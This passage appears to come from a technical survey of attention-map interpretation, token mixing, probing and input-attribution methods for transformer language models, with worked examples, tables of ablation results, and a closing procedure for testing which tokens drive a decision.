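The key and query terms are not always minor. Do and Thai looked for small changes that shrink when the attention weights stay fixed but grow when the weights can change. At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional subspace in which every direction behaves this way. They found similar subspaces in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, though with only two prompts per model. These are selected directions in decoders, so they don't contradict the high correlations in BERT. But they are a reason to repeat the comparison before assuming the correlations hold elsewhere.

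Computing the local shares with the attention weights frozen is more useful. The shares should then match the attention weights to within rounding error, which checks the code. The difference between the frozen and ordinary Jacobians measures the key and query terms. In models that normalise before each block, the derivative has to be taken with respect to the normalised vectors, because otherwise each vector's scaling factor affects its share.

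### From positions back to words

The global shares look very different from attention. After four layers, the Pearson correlation between the two is below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median is below 0.25. The median rank correlation is under 0.7 at layer 3.

The simplified network for "The bank flooded" shows how this happens. Suppose a head in its third layer gives 90 per cent of its weight to the position of "flooded" and 5 per cent to each of the others. The vector at "flooded" already contains a large share of "bank", so the head's output is 13 per cent "The", 42 per cent "bank" and 44 per cent "flooded". An attention map would show one thick line to "flooded" but would not show that "bank" contributes almost as much.

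It is reasonable to conclude that attention weights in upper layers are poor estimates of word shares, but the exact correlation of 0.25 has no direct interpretation. Correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between the two maps, and as the global shares become flatter, it depends increasingly on small differences between nearly equal numbers. Pascual and colleagues also don't report results for an untrained network, which would show how much of the decline comes from depth alone.

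Pascual and colleagues also averaged attention by relative position, dividing by the number of token pairs at each distance to correct for distant pairs being rarer. Heads attended mostly to preceding positions in early layers and mostly to following ones in later layers. German and Arabic versions of BERT followed the same trend. The global shares were much more balanced between the two directions, especially after layer 4. They explain that vectors in the middle layers already contain extra context from preceding tokens, which offsets the later attention to following ones.

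They suggest, based on the attention pattern, that BERT processes language from left to right, as a human reader does. The global result gives little support for this, because by the time the heads favour following positions, they collect words from both sides about equally. BERT also computes all positions at once, so the order of its layers does not correspond to a reading order.

### Stripes, diagonals and blocks

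Attention maps in BERT tend to fall into a few patterns. A vertical stripe means every position attends to the same token, usually [SEP] or [CLS]. A diagonal means positions attend to themselves or a neighbour, and blocks mean each sentence attends within itself. Pascual and colleagues compared these maps with global shares for randomly selected examples. Stripes and diagonals faded, while blocks remained visible up to layer 4.

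Matrix multiplication explains most of this. Let $A$ be the head's attention matrix, and let row $k$ of $M$ contain the contribution shares of the vector at position $k$ in the layer below. If we ignore cancellation and differences in scale, as attention rollout does, the global map is roughly $AM$:

- If $A$ is close to the identity matrix, $AM$ is close to $M$, so the map shows the mixing that earlier layers have already done.
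- If every position attends to [SEP], every row of $AM$ is the [SEP] row of $M$. When the vector at [SEP] depends on the whole text, so does the output of the head.
- If both matrices are block-diagonal, so is their product. Blocks survive as long as earlier layers have mixed words mainly within each sentence.

The disappearance of blocks after layer 4 therefore reflects $M$ more than it reflects the heads. Once earlier layers have mixed information across the sentence boundary, a head can attend only to positions in one sentence and still draw on words from both. Pascual and colleagues conclude that later layers aggregate context more globally. That is true of the input words that contribute, but it doesn't show that later heads attend without regard to the boundary.

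The stripe to [SEP] has two explanations. Pascual and colleagues think BERT stores general context in the [SEP] vector, so a head that appears to attend to a separator is collecting information from the whole text. Clark and colleagues had earlier proposed that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to add nothing when it finds nothing relevant. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* supports the no-op explanation by showing that the short value vectors at [SEP] largely cancel the large weights.

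Shares can't distinguish between these explanations, because they always add up to 1, even when a head's total sensitivity to the words is tiny. The [SEP] vector may well depend on the whole text yet contribute almost nothing to a head's output. Comparing the unnormalised total, $\sum_j \|\partial o_i / \partial x_j\|$, across the heads of a layer would be a good test. If stripe heads have much smaller totals than the others after the output projection, the no-op explanation is the better one. Changing a word and measuring how much the [SEP] contribution changes would test the same point without derivatives. On present evidence, the vector at [SEP] plausibly stores context, but it is doubtful that heads use that context.

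### Different weights, same output

Another objection to attention maps is that different weights can produce the same output. The output of a BERT head has 64 coordinates, so in a text of $n$ tokens, the equation $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ puts 64 conditions on $n$ weights. If $n$ is larger than 64, we can add any vector $\tilde a$ with $\sum_j \tilde a_j v_j = 0$ to the weights without changing the output. These vectors form the null space of the values, which has at least $n - 64$ dimensions.

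Brunner and colleagues show that alternatives also exist among valid attention weights, which must be positive and sum to 1. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes one more dimension along which they can change. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them positive. For texts longer than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of valid weights generally give the same output.

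For example, if three tokens have scalar values of 1, 2 and 3, attention weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. An attention map would highlight the middle token in the first case and the two outer tokens in the second.

Brunner and colleagues propose *effective attention*, which is the weights minus their projection onto the null space. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) computes it by taking the singular value decomposition of the value matrix and removing the directions with singular values of zero. In the example, both sets of weights become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The entries no longer sum to 1, and in other cases they can be negative.

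*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) keeps the sum at 1 by including that condition in the projection. Both sets of weights then become (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), so the two definitions differ on whether token 3 matters more than token 1. This version can still produce negative entries, as when weights of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) become (0.76, 0.33, −0.09).

Effective attention is the shortest vector of weights that reproduces the head's output. It depends only on the output and the values, so it can't show which of the weight patterns that give this output the head used. These patterns can give different outputs when a value changes. If the middle value rises from 2 to 3, the output rises to 2.6 with the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) but only to 2.2 with (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The part of attention in the null space doesn't affect the current output, but it affects the Jacobian. Ordinary attention is therefore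 the better guide to how a head would respond to a changed value.

### Effective attention in BERT

Brunner and colleagues compared the two kinds of attention on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens and became less correlated as length increased. The peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared, as did a peak on punctuation in the last layers. This fits the result for value lengths, because attention to a token whose value vector is zero lies entirely in the null space.

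Sun and Marasović compared effective attention with ordinary attention on five language-understanding tasks, using a classifier that sorts attention maps by visual type. On the paraphrase corpus, switching to effective attention reduced vertical stripes from 31.8 to 13.0 per cent of maps and increased blocks from 3.4 to 25.5 per cent. [SEP] no longer dominated on most tasks, but [CLS] received about as much effective attention as ordinary attention. Measured by the norms in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, [CLS] contributes little, so the two corrections give different results for this token.

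These changes are suspiciously large. Many paraphrase pairs have fewer than 64 tokens, and at that length effective and ordinary attention should be the same. The proportions also shifted on SST-2, whose single sentences are nearly all much shorter than 64 tokens. Sun and Marasović state the null-space condition in terms of the maximum input length, 128 in their experiments, which suggests they included padding. Padding adds rows to the value matrix and creates a null space that the text alone doesn't have. Repeating the analysis without padding would show how much of the shift remains.

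### Can a head produce the alternative weights?

The null-space argument is based on the values and leaves out how a head computes its weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the weights must also come from queries and keys. The score matrix is the product of the queries and the transposed keys, which have 64 dimensions each, so its rank can't exceed 64. They sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each review. Every alternative required a score matrix of full rank, which the head can't produce.

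This doesn't make the weights unique, as Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge. Their alternatives were random, and a random matrix almost always has full rank, so the experiment would probably have missed any low-rank alternatives.

Counting degrees of freedom suggests that many different sets of attention weights can give the same outputs. With 128 tokens, the queries and keys of a BERT head have 16,384 coordinates. About 4,000 of these are redundant, because some joint changes to queries and keys leave all the weights unchanged. Keeping the outputs fixed imposes 8,192 conditions, which leaves roughly 4,000 independent ways to change the weights without changing any output.

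The answer is different if the keys stay as the model computed them. Each position then has 64 query coordinates and 64 output conditions, and the matrix $C_i$ from the query term relates small changes in the query to small changes in the output. If $C_i$ is invertible, any small change to the query changes the output. Non-uniqueness is therefore a serious problem for treating the weights as an explanation of the output alone, but a much smaller one for describing what a given head computed from given keys and values.

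### Which claims about attention hold up

Brunner and colleagues identify two common uses of attention that assume a position still represents its input word: drawing attention as lines between words, and summing the attention to one position over several layers. Whether a claim based on attention holds depends on what it implies about positions, words and outputs.

| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
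| At layer 8, position 12 gives most of its weight to position 3 | Yes, because it describes only the computed weights |
| Word 12 attends to word 3 in layer 1 | Yes, because the vectors have not yet mixed |
| Word 12 collects mostly word 3 in layer 8 | Only if the global shares and a replacement test agree |
| Position 3 supplies most of the head's output | Only after taking the value vectors into account |
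| The head would respond most to a change in the value at position 3 | Yes, for equal changes in the values and fixed attention |
| Word 3 matters most because its position has the highest attention summed over layers | No, because the position holds a different mixture in each layer |

In decoders, attention to sink tokens needs to be treated separately. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that in the tested layers of Mistral-7B, spreading a head's sink weight over the 64 most recent positions did more damage than switching the head off. The paper also sorted the non-sink attention into twelve operations, and in the median head the largest operation accounted for less than a quarter of that attention. A label such as "previous-token head" may therefore describe only a small part of what a head does.

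### Probes that treat a vector as its word

Probing has the same problem as attention maps. A researcher might train a classifier on the vectors at noun positions and report what the model encodes about nouns at each layer. Brunner and colleagues object that such studies often don't check how much of the original word remains in the vector.

High token identifiability answers only part of this objection. It justifies matching most vectors with the words at their positions, but not assuming that everything a probe finds in a vector came from that word. In "The bank flooded", a probe might classify the vector at "bank" as meaning a riverbank. Because "bank" is ambiguous on its own, the probe must be using information from context, and its success shows only that this information has reached that position.

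A test for word identity can also miss some of the context in an embedding. When Brunner and colleagues tried to recover neighbouring words up to three places away, they succeeded less often at greater distances and in deeper layers, even though the total share of context rises with depth. Upper layers seem to keep the effects of neighbouring words in a form that makes the words harder to recover. A probe for grammar or meaning could still use those effects, so a neighbour could influence the probe even when it can't be recovered.

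Projecting the Jacobian onto a linear probe's weight vector can show which input tokens the probe relies on. If the word's own token has the largest share, the probe may just be recognising the word, but if a context word such as "flooded" does, the probe depends mainly on context. Replacing each word in turn is still a useful check for saturated tokens.

It also helps to train a second probe to predict the same property of "bank" from the vector at "flooded". If it does almost as well, the property is available elsewhere in the sentence, so the original result is not specific to the position of "bank". Probes are still useful, but their results are best reported as findings about the vector at a position, since a claim about the word needs the additional evidence from these controls.

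## Attributing a decision to inputs when representations are mixed

A classifier built on a language model takes hidden vectors as input, so an explanation of its decision can mislead in the same way as an attention map. If the vector at position 2 comes mostly from token 1, an explanation that attributes the decision to position 2 points readers to the wrong word.

Brunner and colleagues conclude from this only that accounting for mixing can improve readings of attention, and that some earlier findings may be worth re-examining. It doesn't follow that mixing makes it impossible to attribute a decision to words, which would be a much stronger claim.

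### Where the argument from mixing holds

Let two tokens have one-number embeddings $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 1. Position 1 holds only token 1, position 2 holds a mixture, and a classifier puts most of its weight on position 2:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.7\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2, \qquad s = 0.1\,h_1 + 0.9\,h_2 .$$

Attributing the decision to the hidden vectors alone gives position 2 a 90 per cent share. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives $s = 0.73\,x_1 + 0.27\,x_2$, so token 1 has a 73 per cent share and token 2 has 27 per cent. Treating the 90 per cent as token 2's share therefore overstates that share more than threefold.

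The 90 per cent figure is correct for position 2, since a change to $h_2$ would affect the score nine times as much as an equal change to $h_1$. The error comes from assigning that figure to the input word at position 2. The same error can occur with last-layer attention, gradients that stop at a middle layer, and experiments that overwrite a hidden vector. Overwriting $h_2$ can show that the classifier uses what is stored there, but not which word supplied it.

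Derivatives taken all the way back to the input don't have this problem. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_1} = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.73 ,$$

which counts both the route through position 1 and the route through position 2. Backpropagation does this for every route in a network of any depth, so mixing alone does not defeat input attribution.

Multiplying the classifier's weights by contribution shares can give the wrong attribution. Suppose $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = 0.7\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$, and the classifier computes $s = h_2 - 0.7\,h_1 = 0.3\,x_2$. Token 1 has no effect on this score. But multiplying the sizes of the weights by the shares gives token 1 a total of $0.7 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.7 = 1.4$ and token 2 only 0.3, so token 1 appears to have 82 per cent of the influence. This happens because norms discard signs, so token 1's two contributions add up instead of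 cancelling. A trained classifier may well subtract one position from another, because that is how a linear map recovers one token from a mixture. Attribution therefore has to use the derivative of the decision score itself with respect to the input tokens.

### Redundancy and interaction

Some difficulties remain even when no layer mixes anything. Suppose a film review calls the plot "dull" and the dialogue "tedious", and either word is enough for a classifier to call the review negative. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent, the score is

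$$f = 1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2) .$$

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is zero when both words are present, and the same holds for $x_2$ by symmetry. Removing either word leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Both words would therefore look irrelevant in a gradient map or in a test that removed one word at a time.

Integrated gradients find the effect because they average the derivative along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ the derivative is $1 - \alpha$, and its average is one half, so each word gets half the score. However, a classifier that needs both words gets exactly the same attribution. Take "not" and "funny", with the score $g = x_1 x_2$:

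| At $(1, 1)$ | Either word is enough ($f$) | Both words are needed ($g$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each word | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop after removing one word | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing both words | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only one word kept | 1 | 0 |

Giving each word half of the total is fair in both cases, but it doesn't show whether removing "dull" would change the decision. The gradients differ between the two functions, though a word that has no influence in any context could also have a gradient of zero.

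Recomputing the gradient after a removal can expose redundancy. Once "dull" is gone, the derivative for "tedious" rises from 0 to 1.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers methods with two properties:

- A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline.
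- A *linear* method, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, scores each feature as if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients have both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves a distance of up to $\delta$ from its current value. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and chooses between them by looking only at the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first candidate when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that is true, each taken for the worst model that fits. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

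$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity} .$$

A coin flip already achieves equality, with 0.5 for both.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. The function $f(x) = x$ gets a score of 1 and is rising at the input. Another function could climb from 0 at the baseline to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then fall with a slope of −1 through 1 at the input. It also gets a score of 1, but it is falling at the input. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because we can change one feature's function and leave the rest alone.

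The proof assumes a feature that can vary around its current value, a baseline with some weight outside that neighbourhood, and a class of models rich enough to contain the functions it uses. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet the last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues treat continuous features and state that the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

The result shows that the attribution alone guarantees nothing, but it doesn't show that every attribution from a trained network is wrong. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. HTA is similar, since it measures sensitivity rather than dividing up a total. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when a token returns to its baseline value, because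 the baseline then lies inside the range of interest. The film-review example shows that complete methods can fail in that case too.

The paper also states that, for functions of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, a complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ wrong at least a quarter of the time. This bound seems to require a baseline distribution with a mean of zero, a condition the proposition omits. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline point at 0.8, for example, the error rate is about 2 per cent.

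The experiments support the theorem for small changes to single features. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. In almost every case, integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effect about as well as chance. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on single image pixels. None of the networks processed language, where a token is a far larger part of the input than a pixel, so the error rates may not carry over to language models.

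They propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model. With brute force and ten features, detecting a 1 per cent change in output from a 5 per cent change in the features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to reach 90 per cent sensitivity, and that number grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing the effect of removing one particular token needs only one extra run.

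### Three directions for a next-word decision

Removal tests on language models give more encouraging results for gradients. Liu and colleagues ran these tests on three versions of their projected Jacobian, called Jacobian Scopes. Each version scores input token $t$ by $\|v^\top J_t\|$, where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the final hidden vector $y$ with respect to that token, but uses a different direction $v$. The model multiplies $y$ by a matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary item, and applies a softmax to the result to get next-word probabilities $p$.

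| Method | Direction $v$ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | Row of $W$ for a chosen word | Sensitivity of that word's score |
| Fisher Scope | Leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix | Sensitivity of the whole distribution, along its most sensitive direction |
| Temperature Scope | $y / \lVert y \rVert$ | Sensitivity of the length of $y$, which scales all the word scores |

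The Fisher matrix is

$$F = W^\top \left( \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top \right) W .$$

It shows how much the distribution changes when $y$ moves in each direction. The usual measure of that change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero at the current input and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues therefore use the second-order term. If token $t$'s embedding changes by a small random amount, the average divergence is proportional to

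$$\mathrm{tr}\!\left(J_t^\top F J_t\right) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \| u_i^\top J_t \|^2 ,$$

where $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $F$. Fisher Scope keeps only the first term, which takes one backward pass. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first direction accounts for about 37 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues, yet using up to 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

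We can also estimate the whole sum with little compute. $F$ is the covariance matrix of the rows of $W$ when we draw words with probabilities $p$, so we can draw a few next words from the model, use each word's row minus the average row as $v$, and average the squared scores.

Fisher Scope suits decisions that can have more than one right answer. In translation, for example, several next words may be good, so the gradient for one of them would explain an arbitrary choice.

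Temperature Scope is harder to justify as a measure of confidence. It projects onto the hidden vector's own direction. In Llama, every token would then score zero if the final normalisation had a uniform learned scale, so the score depends on differences between the learned scales. It also misses any change in confidence that comes from a change in the vector's direction.

### Ablation tests on six models

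Liu and colleagues tested the rankings on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains narrative passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context, and IWSLT2017 contains German talks with English translations. For each passage, they replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. They compared the three Scopes with gradient × input, integrated gradients and random removal, using two model sizes each from Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

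The best Scope significantly outperformed the best gradient baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won for Gemma 3 4B on translation. The Scope's winning margins ranged from 0.03 to 0.16, on scores mostly between 1 and 2.

They repeated the test with padding tokens instead of zero vectors. The table shows three of the twelve combinations, and a larger value means a bigger fall in log-probability.

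| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA: zeros / padding | Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA: zeros / padding | Gemma 3 4B, translation: zeros / padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.42 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 / 1.36 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 1.34 / 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.28 / 1.61 | 1.56 / 0.80 | 1.17 / 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 / 1.63 | 1.64 / 0.80 | 1.06 / 0.42 |
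| Temperature Scope | 1.32 / 1.69 | 1.66 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 / 1.69 | 1.67 / 0.80 | 1.20 / 0.46 |

All the gradient methods find tokens that matter more than random ones, which is good evidence that derivatives taken back to the input remain useful in models that mix tokens heavily. The result is much weaker evidence for the new directions, because Semantic Scope is the ordinary gradient norm of a word's score, and in Llama it does almost as well as the other two Scopes. The comparison also slightly favoured the Scopes, because there were three of them and only two baselines, and the best of each group was chosen on the same passages used for the significance test.

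The choice of what replaces removed tokens can matter more than the choice of attribution method. For Gemma 3 1B, integrated gradients performed far worse than the other gradient methods with zero vectors but about as well with padding. For Gemma 3 4B on translation, switching from zero vectors to padding moved Temperature Scope from last among the gradient methods to first. With padding, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations, but for Gemma 3 1B the methods were nearly indistinguishable, and removing random tokens produced more than three quarters of the best method's effect on LAMBADA.

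Temperature Scope does surprisingly well, given that it does not use the correct word and depends on uneven learned scales. One possible explanation is that some tokens have large Jacobians in most directions, so they rank highly for almost any $v$. Random directions would test this, but the comparison does not include them.

The integrated-gradients baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. It used 20 steps from an all-zero input, while Möller and colleagues sometimes needed thousands of steps in sentence encoders. Liu and colleagues blame the path, because Llama's gradients near zero are large and concentrate on the earliest tokens, so this unnatural part of the path dominates the average. A completeness check would help separate this problem from the effect of using too few steps.

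Liu and colleagues list further limitations of their method. It describes a linear approximation around one input and does not explain which components produced the effect. Attention sinks can also raise the scores of early tokens. These limitations affect how to read their example of political bias, in which Llama 3.2 links the predicted word "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". The map shows which input tokens the prediction is sensitive to, but showing that the place name causes the prediction would require swapping it for other places.

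### Positions that store summaries of earlier text

Attributing a decision to a hidden position is most misleading when the word at that position contributes little to its embedding and the model uses the position to store something else. This may be true of the [SEP] token in BERT, and punctuation seems to play a similar role in some decoders.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set hidden vectors to zero after a given layer. The positions of full stops and question marks are necessary if accuracy collapses without their vectors, and sufficient if it stays high when only those vectors remain.

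Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in DeepSeek, and none in Gemma. Part of the GPT-2 result is unsurprising, because the question mark ends the prompt and the model probably computes its answer from that position. In the last layers, the other positions have little further effect on the answer. The result for full stops is more informative. At layer 7, GPT-2 could still answer when only the vectors at full stops were left, so those positions must have contained the facts and rules in some form.

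An experiment that swapped vectors between prompts supports this. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a different prompt, then asked about the new prompt's facts. DeepSeek answered according to the new facts in about 60 per cent of cases when the swap was at layer 4, and in about 20 per cent at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was almost no effect in Gemma.

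Gemma's results illustrate redundancy. In layers 12, 15 and 17, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary, so other positions must have held enough of the same information. If the only test had been to zero the punctuation, the results would have suggested that Gemma stores nothing at the punctuation positions.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, used a different method to look for stored context. They trained a copy of each language model to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's hidden vectors. Reconstruction worked best from determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. Because this method measures what information can be recovered, it shows that these tokens' vectors hold context, but not that the model uses the context stored there.

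They also deleted these tokens from the input and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of other text. For Llama 3 8B the results were:

| Deleted tokens | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Common function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
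| Only tokens that GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3% | 36.0% |

The deletions can't show on their own that minor tokens carry context, though Razzhigaev and colleagues take the losses as further evidence that they do. Performance could also drop because function words have meanings of their own and text without them looks unlike the training data. Deleting a full stop also differs from erasing the vector at its position. Without the full stop, the model can store its summary at the next word instead, so performance may drop only slightly even if the model normally uses the full stop.

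Experiments on hidden vectors and attribution to the input measure different things about a decision. In the logic problem, an experiment on hidden vectors might show that the decision depends on the full stop after "tall" at layer 7. If the content of "Harry" and "tall" reached the decision through that full stop, attribution to the input should credit those two words. Both findings can be true, and together they describe a route from the words to the answer.

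### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are meant to trace such routes explicitly. The 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced them with an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to reproduce their outputs from more interpretable features. For instance, a feature might be active when the text mentions a place in Texas.

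If each layer had a separate transcoder, a feature that persists through the network would tend to appear repeatedly as a new feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a feature contribute directly to the outputs of later layers, which makes the graph less redundant.

The nodes of the graph are the input embeddings, the features active on one prompt, and the scores of possible next words. To compute the links, the method freezes attention patterns, normalisation factors and nonlinearities at their values for that prompt. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, the network is then linear around the prompt. The link from an earlier feature to a later one is

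$$A = a\; r^\top J^+ w ,$$

where $a$ is the earlier feature's activation, $w$ is the direction it writes, $r$ is the direction the later feature reads, and $J^+$ is the frozen Jacobian between the two places. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes the simplest case, with both features at the same position and a direct connection between them. There $J^+$ drops out, and the link is the activation times a fixed overlap between $w$ and $r$. With a cross-layer transcoder, as in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), one adds up the effects of everything the feature writes between its own layer and the target.

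For an input token, the embedding replaces $a\,w$, so the link is the frozen Jacobian times the input embedding, projected onto the feature's input direction. Attribution graphs therefore belong to the same family as the additive variants of gradient attribution, with the advantage that they keep the intermediate steps. For example, a reader can see that a feature at a full stop supports the answer, then follow its links back to "Harry" and "tall".

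Several gaps remain:

- Frozen attention leaves out why a head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding the result to the graph.
- The transcoder doesn't reproduce the feed-forward blocks perfectly. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* represents the difference with error nodes, which have effects on later nodes but no links from the tokens behind them. A route through an error node therefore stops at a hidden position, which brings back the original problem.
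- Readable graphs omit weak links. The multilingual study keeps the features that account for 80 per cent of the effect on the final word score and the links that account for 95 per cent of the remaining effect between nodes.

Redundancy can also make a graph miss the main reason for a decision. The film-review classifier could compute its score as

$$f = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2) ,$$

where the maximum acts as a feature for "neither word is present". When both words are there, this feature is inactive, so it doesn't appear in the graph and neither word has a link to the score. Setting features to other values, which *circuit-tracer* supports, can test the links that the graph shows. It takes changes to the input to reveal a feature that would have become active if both words had been missing.

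### A procedure for decisions

An analysis of one decision can combine gradients with removal tests in five steps.

1. **Define the decision as a number.** The difference between the scores of the chosen answer and its closest rival is usually a good choice, since a probability near 1 has almost no gradient. Fisher Scope is an alternative when several next words are acceptable.

2. **Attribute that number to the input embeddings.** The derivative must run through the whole network. An attribution graph or an experiment on hidden vectors can add the route, but its positions need links back to the input before they can stand for words.

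3. **Remove tokens one at a time, and then keep them one at a time.** A text of 58 tokens needs 58 runs for each test, so there is little reason to check only the highest-ranked tokens, and saturated tokens may rank low. Removing "dull" alone does nothing in the film review, but keeping only "dull" preserves the decision.

4. **Remove groups.** If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the drops from removing two tokens separately and $\Delta_{12}$ is the drop from removing both, their interaction is $\Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$. It is 1 for the classifier that needs either word and −1 for the one that needs both. The 58 tokens form 1,653 pairs, which is still feasible, but about $3 \times 10^{17}$ possible groups. A practical search starts with whole sentences, repeated words and words of similar meaning, then recomputes the gradients after each removal.

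5. **Vary the replacement.** Each test should use at least two substitutes that keep the text the same length, such as padding and plausible words from a masked language model. Removing the same number of random tokens shows how much of the drop comes from damaged text. Fluent substitutes have their own problem, because replacing "dull" with "brilliant" adds new evidence as well as removing the old.

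If the substitutes lead to different rankings, the result depends on the intervention, and the report should give the range. Otherwise, the wording of the claim can follow the test:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A large gradient only | A small change to this token's embedding would affect the score |
| Removing the token changes the decision | The decision depends on this token, given the rest of the text |
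| Only removing a group changes the decision | The decision depends on the group, but on no single member |
| Keeping only the token preserves the decision | The token is enough without the others |
| Changing a hidden vector changes the decision | The decision depends on that position at that layer, whichever words supplied its content |
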